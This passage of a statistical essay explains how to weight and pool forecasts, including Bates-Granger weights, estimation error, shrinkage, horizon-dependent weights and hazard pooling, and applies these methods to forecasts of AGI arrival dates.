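For *m* forecasters, put the variances and covariances of their errors in a square table, Σ, with the variances on the diagonal. Writing **1** for a column of *m* ones, the best weights are

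**w**\* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

and the combined variance is 1/(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**). In words, invert the table, add up each row of the inverse, and rescale these sums so that they total one. Ten forecasters require ten variances and 45 correlations. Wang and colleagues credit Newbold and Granger (1974) with this extension.

Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, shows that this formula gives equal weights whenever every row of Σ adds up to the same total, which can happen even if the forecasters' correlations with one another differ.

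In the simplest case, the errors of *n* equally good forecasters all have the same correlation *r*, and the earlier formula for the variance of their average rearranges to

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Independent forecasters would need fewer people to reach the same variance. Their number is the *effective number* of forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasters count as about two independent ones. Adding more forecasters can't raise this effective number above 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. The limit is five forecasters at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.25 at 0.8.

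Professional forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated. Elliott compared 1,229 pairs of forecasters of American economic output (GDP) and found only one pair whose errors were negatively correlated. Few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1, partly because surprises in the economy affect everyone's forecasts at once.

The effective number matters most when a pool mixes a survey with individual forecasts. Suppose a survey has 100 respondents whose errors each have a standard deviation of ten years and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. A modeller outside the survey is as accurate as a single respondent. If the modeller's errors are independent of the respondents' errors, the Bates-Granger weight on the modeller is 34%. The weight falls to 25% if the modeller's errors have a correlation of 0.25 with each respondent's. It falls to 1% if that correlation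 is 0.5, because the modeller is then equivalent to a 101st respondent. The modeller's weight therefore depends far more on how different the evidence is than on how many people answered the survey.

### What Bates and Granger did

The airline forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts* came from a 1963 paper by Barnard, who predicted the world's airline passenger miles one month ahead. One set used a Box-Jenkins model, which estimates how each month's figure depends on earlier ones. The other used exponential smoothing, which averages past figures and gives recent months more weight. Because a new figure arrived every month, Bates and Granger could compute weights from the errors so far and apply them to the next month's forecasts.

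They proposed five rules for doing this. Two of them use the full formula with covariances, and the other three pretend that the errors are uncorrelated, which makes each weight proportional to one over the forecaster's past mean squared error:

*w*ᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₘ²)

The rules also differ in how quickly old errors lose influence. Some use only a recent window of errors, some count recent errors more heavily, and one moves the weights only part of the way from their previous values toward the newly calculated ones.

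Ignoring covariances rules out negative weights and leaves much less to estimate. If two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the better forecaster gets a weight of 0.8 whatever the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.2, the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.928, close to the minimum of 0.914. At 0.6 the variance is 1.184, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone but still much better than equal weights. Wang and colleagues report that larger studies in 1974 and 1983 found that combinations ignoring correlations did better than those that tried to include them.

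Bates and Granger also combined two forecasts of an output index for gas, electricity and water, one from a straight trend line and one from an exponential curve. Clements describes a later reanalysis of the 16 forecasts for 1950 to 1965. It scored them before and after adding each method's average past error to its next forecast, to correct for bias:

| Sum of squared errors | Original forecasts | After correcting for bias |
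|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 263.3 | 211.9 |
| Exponential curve | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Best fixed combination | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Weight on the straight line | 0.16 | −0.22 |

Before the correction, combining helped because the straight line was usually too low and the exponential curve too high. After the correction, every mix that gave both a positive weight was worse than the exponential curve alone. The weights in the last row also rely on hindsight, since nobody could have computed them before 1965.

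### Why equal weights keep winning

In theory, the best weights do at least as well as equal ones, but forecasters can only estimate them. Smith and Wallis (2009) used simulations and an economic example to show that the error in these estimates can explain the forecast combination puzzle. When the best weights are close to equal, estimating them adds noise and gains almost nothing. They advised anyone who estimates weights to leave out the covariances between forecast errors. In one well-known example, they found that the simple average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

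Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the cost mathematically. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the noise in it adds

variance of the estimated weight × variance of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

to the variance of the combined forecast. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, the second factor is 4.2. An estimated weight that scatters around 0.857 with a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore adds 0.17 to the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.36, it adds about 0.54 and wipes out the whole advantage over equal weights. Estimation can also bias the combination even when both forecasts are unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts usually come from the same data, but this effect was negligible in the paper's simulations.

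Those simulations used 30 past observations to weight two forecasts of an artificial series. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the full Bates-Granger weight generally raised the variance by 3% to 4% compared with equal weights. Estimating the weight without the covariance raised it much less. When one forecast was far more accurate than the other, estimated weights cut the variance by up to about 15%.

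Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, examined how much weights estimated from past errors can improve on equal weights. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about the American economy, and found 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights necessarily beat equal ones on the data used to set them, but on new data equal weights did better in about half of the groups. The groups share many members, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate tests.

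The professionals were too alike for weights to make much difference. Their error variances were similar, and their errors remained positively correlated even after Elliott and Liao removed an estimate of the surprises that affected everyone. When they simulated four to eight such forecasters with random correlations, the best weights usually reduced the error by less than 5%. The result depends on this similarity. In simulations that allowed the best weights to be negative, weights estimated from 100 past outcomes often beat the average.

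Forecasters of AI milestones may differ in skill more than professional economists do, because there is no record of outcomes with which to weed out the bad ones. The best weights could therefore be far from equal, but nobody can estimate them without outcomes.

### How many outcomes it takes to break even

Elliott and Liao give a simple condition for when estimated weights are worth using. With *m* forecasters and *T* past outcomes, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T*. There are *m* − 1 weights to estimate, since the last one follows from the others. Estimated weights pay only if

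relative gain from the best weights > (*m* − 1)/*T*

For two forecasters and 30 outcomes, the cost is 1/30, or 3.3%, which agrees well with the simulations by Claeskens and colleagues. Five forecasters and a possible gain of 5% require more than 80 resolved forecasts from each person:

| Number of forecasters | Outcomes needed for a 5% gain | For a 10% gain | For a 20% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 20 | more than 10 | more than 5 |
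| 5 | more than 80 | more than 40 | more than 20 |
| 10 | more than 180 | more than 90 | more than 45 |

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the forecasters' skill never changes.

Unforeseeable events make the condition harder to meet. In the two-forecaster example with a correlation of 0.2, equal weights have a variance 59% higher than the best weights. If a shared surprise adds a variance of 10 to both forecasters' errors, the best weight is still 0.857, but the variance is 10.9 with the best weights and 11.45 with equal weights, a difference of only 5%. A new invention or a war would affect all AI timelines in this way, so even large differences in skill might yield only a small relative gain.

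Elliott and Liao also found that, assuming equally accurate forecasters, no negative correlations and no negative weights, averaging does worst when a pool contains a few forecasters with independent errors and many near-copies of one another. The best weights then ignore the near-copies and average the rest equally. In a simulation with eight forecasters, two of them independent, the mean squared error was 1.73 for the simple average and 1.61 for weights estimated from 100 outcomes. Searching for the best group to average reduced the error to 1.53, close to the minimum of 1.50. Dropping copied timeline forecasts before averaging can give much of the same benefit without requiring any outcomes.

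### Moving only part of the way from equal weights

*Shrinkage* is a compromise between equal and estimated weights. If *a* is the share of the distance to move, then

weight used = (1 − *a*) × equal weight + *a* × estimated weight

Because the variance curve is U-shaped, going halfway to the true best weights captures three quarters of the possible gain. It also cuts the cost of noise in the estimated weights to a quarter. If *G* is the relative gain from the best weights and *N* = (*m* − 1)/*T* is the relative cost of estimating them, the best share to move is

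*a* = *G* / (*G* + *N*)

At the break-even point *G* equals *N*, so the best weights are halfway between equal and estimated weights. With five forecasters, a possible gain of 5% and only 20 outcomes, *N* is 20% and *a* is one fifth. The expected error is then 4% above the minimum, compared with 5% for equal weights and 20% for fully estimated ones. Improving on equal weights by that one percentage point requires knowing *G*. In Elliott and Liao's simulations with random correlations, shrinkage and simple averaging had almost identical errors.

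Wang and colleagues describe a Bayesian version from Clemen and Winkler (1986), in which the analyst states a prior view of the variances and correlations and decides how many outcomes that view should count as. If it counts as 20 outcomes and five real ones have come in, the data contribute a fifth of the estimate. Before any outcomes come in, the weights depend entirely on the prior view, so they are equal if the analyst treats all the forecasters alike.

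### Trained weights at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The COVID-19 Hub had far more outcomes to score forecasts against than any group that forecasts AI milestones, yet weighting teams by past scores still gave mixed results. Ray and colleagues tested a combined forecast that kept the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. They estimated one number that set how strongly past scores affected all the weights, rather than a separate weight for each team.

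While the researchers were developing the method, weights improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths. They then stopped changing the method and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weights still improved the forecasts of deaths, but the combined forecasts of cases were worse than with equal weights.

A few teams were consistently good at forecasting deaths. Reported cases gave early warning of deaths, and the best models used them. Cases had no comparable early signal, and skill at forecasting them changed quickly. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by far. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Its weight, which was based on past errors, rose while its accuracy was falling. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron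 wave.

The Hub adopted weights for its official death forecasts in November 2021. From January 2022 it capped each team's weight at 0.3. Retrospective tests had shown that a cap at about that level greatly improved the weighted case forecasts and made little difference to the death forecasts. In Europe, weighted forecasts did worse than an equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left some countries with very few forecasts.

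Forecasting AI timelines seems more like forecasting the Hub's cases than its deaths. No early signal is known to predict when AGI will arrive as reliably as infections predict deaths, and a forecaster who was right about a recent burst of progress may simply always expect faster progress.

### Testing the assumptions on AI timelines

The Bates-Granger formula assumes that forecasters are right on average. Neither a simple average nor any other weights that add up to one can remove a bias that all forecasters share. Biases that differ between forecasters can be corrected. Suppose forecaster A's dates are on average five years too late, with a standard deviation of one year, while B is right on average with a standard deviation of four years. Their mean squared errors are 26 and 16, so the version of the formula without covariances gives A 38% of the weight. If A's bias is subtracted first,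 A's share rises to 94%. But estimating that bias takes a record of more than one outcome, because a single five-year error could be due to bias or chance.

The formula also assumes that the variances and correlations stay the same. Bates and Granger's rules for disregarding old errors deal with gradual change, but they leave fewer outcomes to learn from. People who forecast AI change their methods after a surprise, and a survey's respondents change from round to round. An old error may come from a method the forecaster has dropped or a respondent who no longer takes part.

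The hardest problem is that the method needs repeated outcomes. Suppose one milestone was reached in 2040, and two forecasters had predicted 2036 and 2034, for errors of +4 and +6. The full formula has no unique answer, because a covariance matrix estimated from one outcome has no inverse. Choosing the weights that would have made the combined error zero gives 3 and −2. If the same forecasters predict 2050 and 2060 for the next milestone, those weights give a combined date of 2030, earlier than either forecast.

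Ignoring covariances gives weights of 69% and 31%, which look more sensible but are mostly due to luck. If two forecasters are equally good and have independent, bell-shaped errors, weights set from one outcome have a 41% chance of giving one forecaster more than 90% of the weight. Even after ten outcomes, there is a 20% chance that one forecaster gets more than 70%.

Counting outcomes can also overstate the evidence about a forecaster. Fifteen annual forecasts of AGI by the same person will eventually produce fifteen errors, but all from one event. Errors on different milestones aren't independent either, because one burst of progress can bring many milestones forward together. If a forecaster's errors on 40 milestones have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they provide about as much information on that person's bias as three independent errors would.

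When too few outcomes are known, analysts can sensibly start by giving equal weight to sources that rely on different evidence and having sources that largely repeat one another share a single weight. An analyst may have good reasons to adjust these weights, such as a forecaster's record on related questions, but the adjustments should be small. A cap like the Hub's also limits the damage if the analyst has misjudged a forecaster.

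Finally, the errors must have a finite variance. A forecast date has an infinite error if the milestone never happens, and a milestone that is still open gives only a lower bound on the error. Leaving out open milestones would favour forecasters whose dates tend to be too early, because someone who predicted 2020 for one of them would not be penalised.

A long tail makes the variance hard to estimate even when it is finite. If waiting times follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, estimating their variance to a given relative precision takes about 56 times as many outcomes as it would for a normal distribution.

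### What working in log years repairs

One remedy for skewed errors is to compare waiting times by their ratio. Measure both the forecast wait and the actual wait from the day of the forecast, and define

log error = ln(actual wait) − ln(forecast wait)

If someone forecasts a wait of ten years, arrival after five years gives an error of −5 years and arrival after twenty gives +10. The log errors are −0.69 and +0.69, because one wait was half the forecast and the other was double. Bates-Granger weights can be calculated from the variances and covariances of these log errors.

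Taking logs turns lognormal errors into normal ones, so a few very late arrivals no longer dominate the variance estimates. It also removes the one-sided limit on errors in years, because log errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions. Short and long waits are then on the same scale, so forecasting 20 years when the wait is 40 counts the same as forecasting two years when the wait is four.

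The combined forecast becomes a weighted geometric mean of the waits. For waits of 10 and 30 years with weights of 0.857 and 0.143, this mean is 11.7 years, while the weighted arithmetic mean is 12.9 years. The weights minimise the variance of the log error, so they may not be the best weights for errors measured in years.

Taking logs creates a problem for very short waits. A milestone that arrives after four months when the forecast was one month has the same log error as one that arrives after 40 years when the forecast was ten. A few short-term misses can therefore outweigh errors of several decades, although a planner would care much more about the decades. Forecasters who think the milestone has already happened forecast a wait of zero, which has no logarithm.

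A forecast of "never" is still infinite on a log scale, and a milestone that hasn't been reached still gives only a lower bound on the wait. A bias that all forecasters share becomes a shared ratio, such as every wait being twice as long as forecast, and no set of weights removes it. The log scale also doesn't add outcomes, so weighting five forecasters still requires more than 80 outcomes when the possible gain in log error is 5%.

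## Letting the weights change with the forecast horizon

The forecaster who deserves the most trust about 2028 may not deserve the most trust about 2060. Someone who extends a trend in AI performance may be better at forecasting the next two years, while someone who uses a *reference class*, meaning the record of comparable past inventions, may be better at forecasting the next thirty. Giving each forecaster a separate weight for each horizon, instead of a single weight, would allow for this. Economic and epidemic forecasters can do this safely, but for an event that happens only once it can produce an impossible curve, in which the probability that the event has happened by a given year falls as the year gets later.

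### Why the best weights depend on the horizon

The Bates-Granger formula already allows the weights to change with the forecast horizon. Wang and colleagues define its covariance matrix, Σ, for the errors of forecasts made *h* steps ahead, so each horizon has its own matrix and its own best weights.

Suppose two models forecast an index of AI capability. The trend model's errors grow with the horizon, because a small mistake about the rate of progress adds up year after year. Let their standard deviation be half a point for each year ahead. The reference-class model has errors with a standard deviation of five points at every horizon. If the two models' errors are independent, the best weights are:

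| Horizon | Trend model's standard deviation | Reference class's standard deviation | Best weight on the trend model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 point | 5 points | 96% |
| 10 years | 5 points | 5 points | 50% |
| 30 years | 15 points | 5 points | 10% |

These weights depend entirely on how fast the errors grow, and real errors may not follow this pattern. Grant (2019) combined forecasts of nine components of household consumption. Autoregressive models, which project a series from its own recent values, did better at short horizons, while models with trend terms and relative prices tended to do better at longer ones. So it isn't obvious that an AI trend should get less weight at longer horizons.

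### Tests where outcomes keep arriving

In Grant's results, weights set from past performance beat equal weights for every component at the longer horizons of one to three years. But three years ahead, a single model with relative prices and linear trends beat the weighted combination for five of the nine components.

A more direct test compares one shared set of weights with a separate set for each horizon. Ray and colleagues ran this test while developing the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecasts, which covered one to four weeks ahead. Their usual method gave each team one weight for all four weeks. For the test, they scored the teams separately at each horizon and re-estimated how strongly those scores should affect the weights. For reported cases, separate weights slightly improved the forecasts one and two weeks ahead and slightly worsened those three and four weeks ahead.

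They suggest two reasons. Errors are larger at long horizons, so long-range performance dominates a shared set of weights, which leaves some room for improvement at short range. The other reason is a shortage of outcomes. If the weights use forecasts from the last *a* weeks, the number of weekly rounds with known outcomes at a horizon of *h* weeks is

*a* − *h* + 1

A four-week window includes outcomes for four rounds of one-week forecasts but only one round of four-week forecasts. A longer window should therefore reduce the damage at long horizons, and it did. Ray and colleagues considered using separate weights for the near weeks and shared information for the later ones, but the gains were so small that they kept a single set.

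Far fewer long-range forecasts can be checked for AI. Someone who has published a forecast every year since 2016 will have ten one-year forecasts to check by the end of 2026, but only one ten-year forecast. Their first twenty-year forecast can't be checked until 2036.

The Hub also tried separate weights for each probability level, so that a team could count for more in the middle of the range than in its tails. This made the scores worse, and the combined forecasts became narrower and less well calibrated in the tails. Timeline forecasters would be doing the same if they trusted one person for the 10% date and another for the 90% date.

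A much larger comparison covers 3,568 series, including electricity use, taxi rides and cash withdrawals. Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, forecast each series up to 18 steps ahead, which means nine hours for the taxi rides and 18 weeks for the weekly series. They tried four ways of setting weights along the horizon:

- average each model's performance over all 18 steps and use one set of weights
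- estimate separate weights for each step
- estimate weights for the first step and use them for every later step
- estimate weights for the last step and use them for every earlier step

The choice among these made no significant difference. How a method turned past errors into weights mattered far more, and the two best methods did best when they used the first-step weights at every horizon. One gives more weight to models with small errors over the last 50 observations. The other trains a second model to predict the size of each forecaster's next error.

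The advantage of unequal weights also shrank as the forecast horizon grew. Five of the eight methods typically beat equal weights one step ahead, but only two did at 18 steps. In this comparison, adjusting the weights helped least for distant dates, which is where people most want to adjust them for AI forecasts.

Separate weights for each horizon are nevertheless common where new outcomes arrive regularly. The European Central Bank surveys more than a hundred forecasters every quarter, and *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) combines forecasts separately for each economic variable at each horizon. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) estimates one set of weights on 56 models for American inflation a quarter ahead and another for inflation a year ahead. For weather models, *Multi-model Cross Pollination in Time* (2016) limits the noise by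 combining the best two models at each horizon, then adding the third best to the result, and so on.

*FACTS-MAS* (Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan, 2026) uses a rule that AI forecasters could borrow. Its system forecasts housing inventory in 15 American metropolitan areas 4, 8 and 13 weeks ahead, and lets the weights depend on the horizon or on market conditions only when there are enough past forecasts to support the distinction. Weights that depend on market conditions require at least 13 different weeks of data, and otherwise the system uses the pooled weights. Even with this precaution, the combination was no more accurate than a single well-tuned exponential smoothing model. Any rule of this kind would give AGI forecasts for 2050 the pooled weights.

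### A pooled curve that falls

The number of COVID-19 cases next week and the number four weeks from now are different quantities, so the weights for each can be chosen separately. But the chance of AGI by 2035 can't be smaller than the chance of AGI by 2030, because both concern the same event, so the weights for the two dates must be chosen to keep the combined forecast from falling between them.

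Suppose trend model A and reference class B give these probabilities, and someone lowers A's weight from 0.8 to 0.3 between the two dates:

| By the year | Trend model A | Reference class B | Weight on A | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% | 15% | 0.3 | 33% |

Both forecasts rise, but the pool falls by 17 percentage points, which implies a −17% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035. Each row is defensible alone if one trusts A about 2030 and B about 2035, but one person can't consistently believe both rows.

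The derivative of the pooled curve shows when this happens. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight on A at date *t*, so that the pool is *F*(*t*) = *w*(*t*)*A*(*t*) + (1 − *w*(*t*))*B*(*t*). By the product rule,

*F*′(*t*) = *w*(*t*)*A*′(*t*) + (1 − *w*(*t*))*B*′(*t*) + *w*′(*t*)(*A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*))

The first two terms are the forecasters' own yearly probabilities, which are never negative. The third comes only from moving the weights. It is negative when weight moves away from whichever curve is higher, and the pool falls if it outweighs the other two. When A is the higher curve, the pool keeps rising only as long as

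rate at which A loses weight < (*w*(*t*)*A*′(*t*) + (1 − *w*(*t*))*B*′(*t*)) / (*A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*))

In the example, A's curve rises by three points a year after 2030 and B's by one, so the numerator starts at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points. The gap between the curves is 50 points, so A's weight can fall by at most about 0.05 a year at first, but the planned cut is 0.1 a year. The limit also tightens as the curves move apart. In 2035, any weight on A below 0.58 would put the pool under 50%.

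With more than two forecasters, the last term becomes the sum of *w*ᵢ′(*t*)*F*ᵢ(*t*) over all of them. The risk is greatest where forecasters disagree most, which is also where the choice of weights matters most. Averaging dates doesn't avoid the problem, because if the weights change with the probability level, the pooled date for 60% can come before the pooled date for 50%.

Moving weight the other way produces an error that is easier to miss. If A's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the pool goes from 25% in 2030 to 63% in 2035. The curve rises, so it passes the obvious check, but it implies a 38% chance that AGI arrives in those five years, when A's forecast gives 15% and B's gives 5%. Most of the 38% comes from the change in weights rather than from either forecast.

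### Pooling hazards instead

One repair is to apply the weights to hazards rather than to cumulative probabilities. Forecaster *i*'s hazard for the period from *s* to *t*, written *h*ᵢ, is the probability they give to the milestone happening in that period if it has not happened by *s*. It equals the probability they give to the milestone happening between *s* and *t*, divided by the probability they give to it not having happened by *s*, as in the earlier formula for updating an old forecast.

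From 2030 to 2035, A's hazard is 15/40, or 37.5%, and B's is 5/90, or about 5.6%. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the pooled hazard is 15.1%. The pooled chance of AGI by 2030 is 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that it has not arrived by then. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.151 gives a chance of about 42% that AGI has not arrived by 2035, so the chance that it has is about 58%.

This curve can't fall, because each period removes between 0% and 100% of the remaining probability. *GrAFT-PDX* (2026), which models how long mice with transplanted human tumours survive, relies on the same fact. Fitting a flexible curve directly, it warns, can yield survival probabilities that exceed one, become negative or increase with time, so it models the hazard and calculates the survival curve from that. Any non-negative hazard gives a valid curve.

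Health economists use related methods to vary how much they rely on different evidence along a survival curve. A clinical trial may follow patients for a few years, but a health service deciding whether to pay for the drug needs survival estimates that cover decades. *Adaptive spline-based weighting functions for blended survival curve extrapolation* points out that a model may fit the trial period well and still imply an implausible long-term tail. Che, Green and Baio (2022), in *Blended Survival Curves*, therefore mix a flexible model of the observed period with a second model based on assumptions about long-term survival. Zhu, Hemstock and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Survival Extrapolation with Blended Hazards*, blend hazards so that a drug's effect can fade after patients stop taking it, instead of assuming that the trial's trend continues.

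This is close to replacing an AI trend with a reference class at longer horizons, but the medical evidence is much better. Thousands of patients die at known dates, and disease registries follow some of them for decades. The software package *survextrap* (2023) can combine trial data with such registries or with experts' judgements, but only the judgements would be available for AGI. The package's long-term estimates are precise only if the long-term data are strong.

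The result of hazard pooling depends on the length of the periods. The example above treats everything up to 2030 as one period and the next five years as another. With the same weights and very short periods, the pooled probability would be about 53% by 2030 and 61% by 2035. Anyone who publishes a hazard pool should therefore state the period length.

Answers of 100% also cause problems when hazards are pooled. With constant weights and very short periods, the pooled chance that the milestone has *not* happened is the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' chances. If one forecaster's curve reaches 100%, their chance of "not yet" is zero, so the pool goes to 100% however small their weight. An answer of 0% does not force the pool to 0%. Many ESPAI respondents answered 100% for distant years, so a hazard pool of the survey would need an arbitrary upper limit.

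### The updating that a linear pool already does

Hazard pooling with preset weights has a more serious drawback. A linear pool with constant weights already shifts towards the later forecasts as years pass without the milestone, and hazard pooling with preset weights lacks this adjustment.

Write *S*ᵢ(*s*) = 1 − *F*ᵢ(*s*) for forecaster *i*'s probability that the milestone has not happened by *s*. Forecaster *i* gives the period from *s* to *t* a probability of *S*ᵢ(*s*)*h*ᵢ. The linear pool gives it the weighted sum of these probabilities, and gives "not yet by *s*" the weighted sum of the *S*ᵢ(*s*). Dividing one by the other gives the pool's own hazard:

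pooled hazard = Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*s*)*h*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*s*)

So the linear pool is also an average of hazards, but with weights proportional to *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*s*) rather than *w*ᵢ. These weights follow from Bayes' rule if *w*ᵢ is the initial probability that forecaster *i* has the right model, since *S*ᵢ(*s*) is the probability that model gave to no arrival by *s*. Forecasters who expected an early arrival therefore lose weight when it doesn't happen.

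In the example, A starts with a weight of 0.8 and gave a 40% chance of no AGI by 2030, while B starts with 0.2 and gave 90%. Multiplying each weight by that chance gives 0.32 for A and 0.18 for B, so A's weight for the following period is 0.32/0.50, or 64%. The pooled hazard is then 26%, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 63%, the same as the linear pool's 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 15%. If A's weight stayed at 0.8 even after 2030 passed without AGI, the hazard pool would give 66%.

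The difference grows with time. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, another gives 2%, and both start with half the weight:

| Years without AGI | Linear pool's weight on the 20% forecaster | AGI by then, linear pool | AGI by then, constant hazard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| 10 | 12% | 54% | 69% |
| 20 | 2% | 66% | 90% |

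The 20% forecaster gave only about a 1% chance to twenty years without AGI. If those twenty years pass without AGI, that forecast has almost no weight left in the linear pool. It still has half the weight in the hazard pool, where the chance of AGI in the next year is 11%.

The same thing happens with the previous pair of bell curves, centred on 2035 and 2055. A pool of the two forecasters' hazards, with equal weights and short periods, reaches 50% in 2038, seven years before the three pools compared above. After 2035, the first forecaster's hazard climbs steeply because the bell curve has little probability left for later years, and the pool still gives that hazard half the weight.

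The hazard method that Cunen and colleagues applied to autumn's first freeze doesn't have this fault. They used two sets of simulated weather, with a weight ω on the first. If the freeze comes on a given day in *d*₁ runs of the first set and *d*₂ of the second, and had not come earlier in *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, the pooled hazard for that day is

(ω*d*₁ + (1 − ω)*d*₂) / (ω*n*₁ + (1 − ω)*n*₂)

A set loses influence as its runs freeze, because *n* counts only the runs that have not frozen. This gives exactly the linear pool if the two sets are the same size and every run continues until the freeze, but the two methods differ if some runs end earlier.

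Someone who wants both the updating and a preset shift can use hazard weights proportional to *v*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*s*), where *v*ᵢ is the weight chosen for the period. If *v* is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B after 2030, A's actual weight is 16%, and the pooled probability reaches 55% by 2035.

The automatic updating can cut a forecaster's weight too much if their curve is too narrow. By 2045, the forecaster centred on 2035 has only 2% of the weight in the linear pool, which explains the flat stretch between the pool's two peaks. That low weight is right if the forecaster's whole view of AI has failed. If the view was reasonable but the forecaster was overconfident about the date, it is better to widen their curve before pooling than to stop updating everyone's weights.

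### Smoothing the weights or forcing the curve to rise

Two simpler repairs still apply the weights to the cumulative probabilities. The first is to change the weights more slowly as the horizon grows. The second is to change them as planned and then correct the pooled curve wherever it decreases.

The pooled curve can keep rising if the weights change slowly enough. Lowering A's weight only to 0.7 by 2035 gives a pool of 57%, up from 50% for 2030. But A's weight could not drop to the planned 0.3 before about 2049 without making the curve fall. Even if A's curve had reached 100%, a pool with 0.3 on A would stay below 50% until B reached about 29%, which would take until then at B's rate of one point a year.

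The usual ways to keep a curve from falling are a running maximum and isotonic regression. A running maximum replaces each value with the highest value so far, so the pool stays at 50% in 2035. Isotonic regression finds the curve that never falls and has the smallest squared distance from the original. Here it averages the two values, giving 41.5% for both dates, so a decision about whom to trust in 2035 changes the 2030 forecast.

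The hazard offers a better check than asking whether the curve rises. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, A gives it a 37.5% chance in the next five years and B gives it 5.6%. A sensible pool should be somewhere in between:

| Method | By 2030 | By 2035 | Chance in 2030–35 if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, A's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | 50% | 33% | −34% |
| The same, with a running maximum | 50% | 50% | 0% |
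| The same, with isotonic regression | 41.5% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Linear pool, A's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 50% | 57% | 14% |
| Hazard pool, A's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | 50% | 58% | 15% |
| Hazard pool with the same weights and updating | 50% | 55% | 11% |
| Linear pool, A's weight stays at 0.8 | 50% | 63% | 26% |

Both forced curves fail the check. They rule out AGI for five years in which both forecasters think it could arrive, so anyone planning with them would treat those years as safe. The slowly changing pool passes only because its weights shift so little, and a longer curve would have to be checked in every period. Hazard pools and linear pools with constant weights always pass. The earlier pool in which A gained weight fails, because its hazard for 2030 to 2035 was 51%, higher than either forecaster's.

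If the weights must change, then, they should change on the hazards, with the updating left in.

### Choosing weights for dates nobody has reached

We can't tell from any of this what the weights for 2050 should be. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) study weights that can be updated only with outcomes that arrive after the horizon has passed. They found that updating the weights this way works only if the forecasters change slowly compared with the delay. The delay can be a day for electricity demand, but for a thirty-year AI forecast, someone would have to use roughly the same method for thirty years before we could learn anything about it from the first error.

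Kim and colleagues also mention a method from Hassoun and colleagues (2026) that sets weights before any outcome is known. It combines forecasts of something that resolves only at the end of a period, and bases the weights on abrupt changes in the forecasts. Such changes could show who reacts to news about AI and when, but not whether the reaction was right.

Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer, since their models make projections for the end of the century. Knutti (2017) points out that weather forecasters can measure skill by checking forecasts repeatedly, whereas confidence in a climate projection has to come from understanding the climate system and whether the model captures the relevant processes. He accepts that this confidence is partly subjective. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010) reports little agreement on how to tell good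 models from bad ones and raises the concern that researchers use the same data to build, evaluate and weight the models. The same concern applies to an AI trend model if the main reason to trust it is its close fit to the benchmark scores that its author used to build it.

Seasonal forecasts provide some evidence on how bad weights affect accuracy, because their outcomes arrive within months. Weigel argues in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* that weights based on performance can improve a combination if there is enough data, such as forecasts that today's models produce for past seasons. Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) applied lessons from seasonal forecasting to climate projections in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*. According to a summary in *Projection Of Temperature And Precipitation For 2020-2100 For Tehran Region* (2021), they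 found that accurate weights reduce errors, but weights that don't reflect the models' skill do worse on average than equal weights.

A small calculation shows how confident one should be before departing from equal weights. Take the earlier pair of forecasters with uncorrelated errors, one with twice the other's standard deviation, and suppose that this is how they would do at a distant horizon. The combined variance was 0.8 with the best weights and 1.25 with equal weights. With the best weights the wrong way round, it would be 2.6. Guessing which forecaster is better pays only if

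0.8*p* + 2.6(1 − *p*) < 1.25

where *p* is the probability of guessing right. This requires *p* to be above 75%. Few people could justify that much confidence about whether trends or reference classes will do better for AI in 2050, especially when Grant's trend models did better at the longer horizons. A smaller departure from equal weights needs less confidence but also gains less.

One could instead use a forecaster's near-term record to weight their forecasts of distant dates, although it is uncertain whether short-range skill carries over. Or one could base the weights on how each method works. For example, a trend in computing power depends on spending, and if spending has doubled every year, it can't keep doubling until 2060. This is a good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation to 2060, even before any forecasts have resolved.

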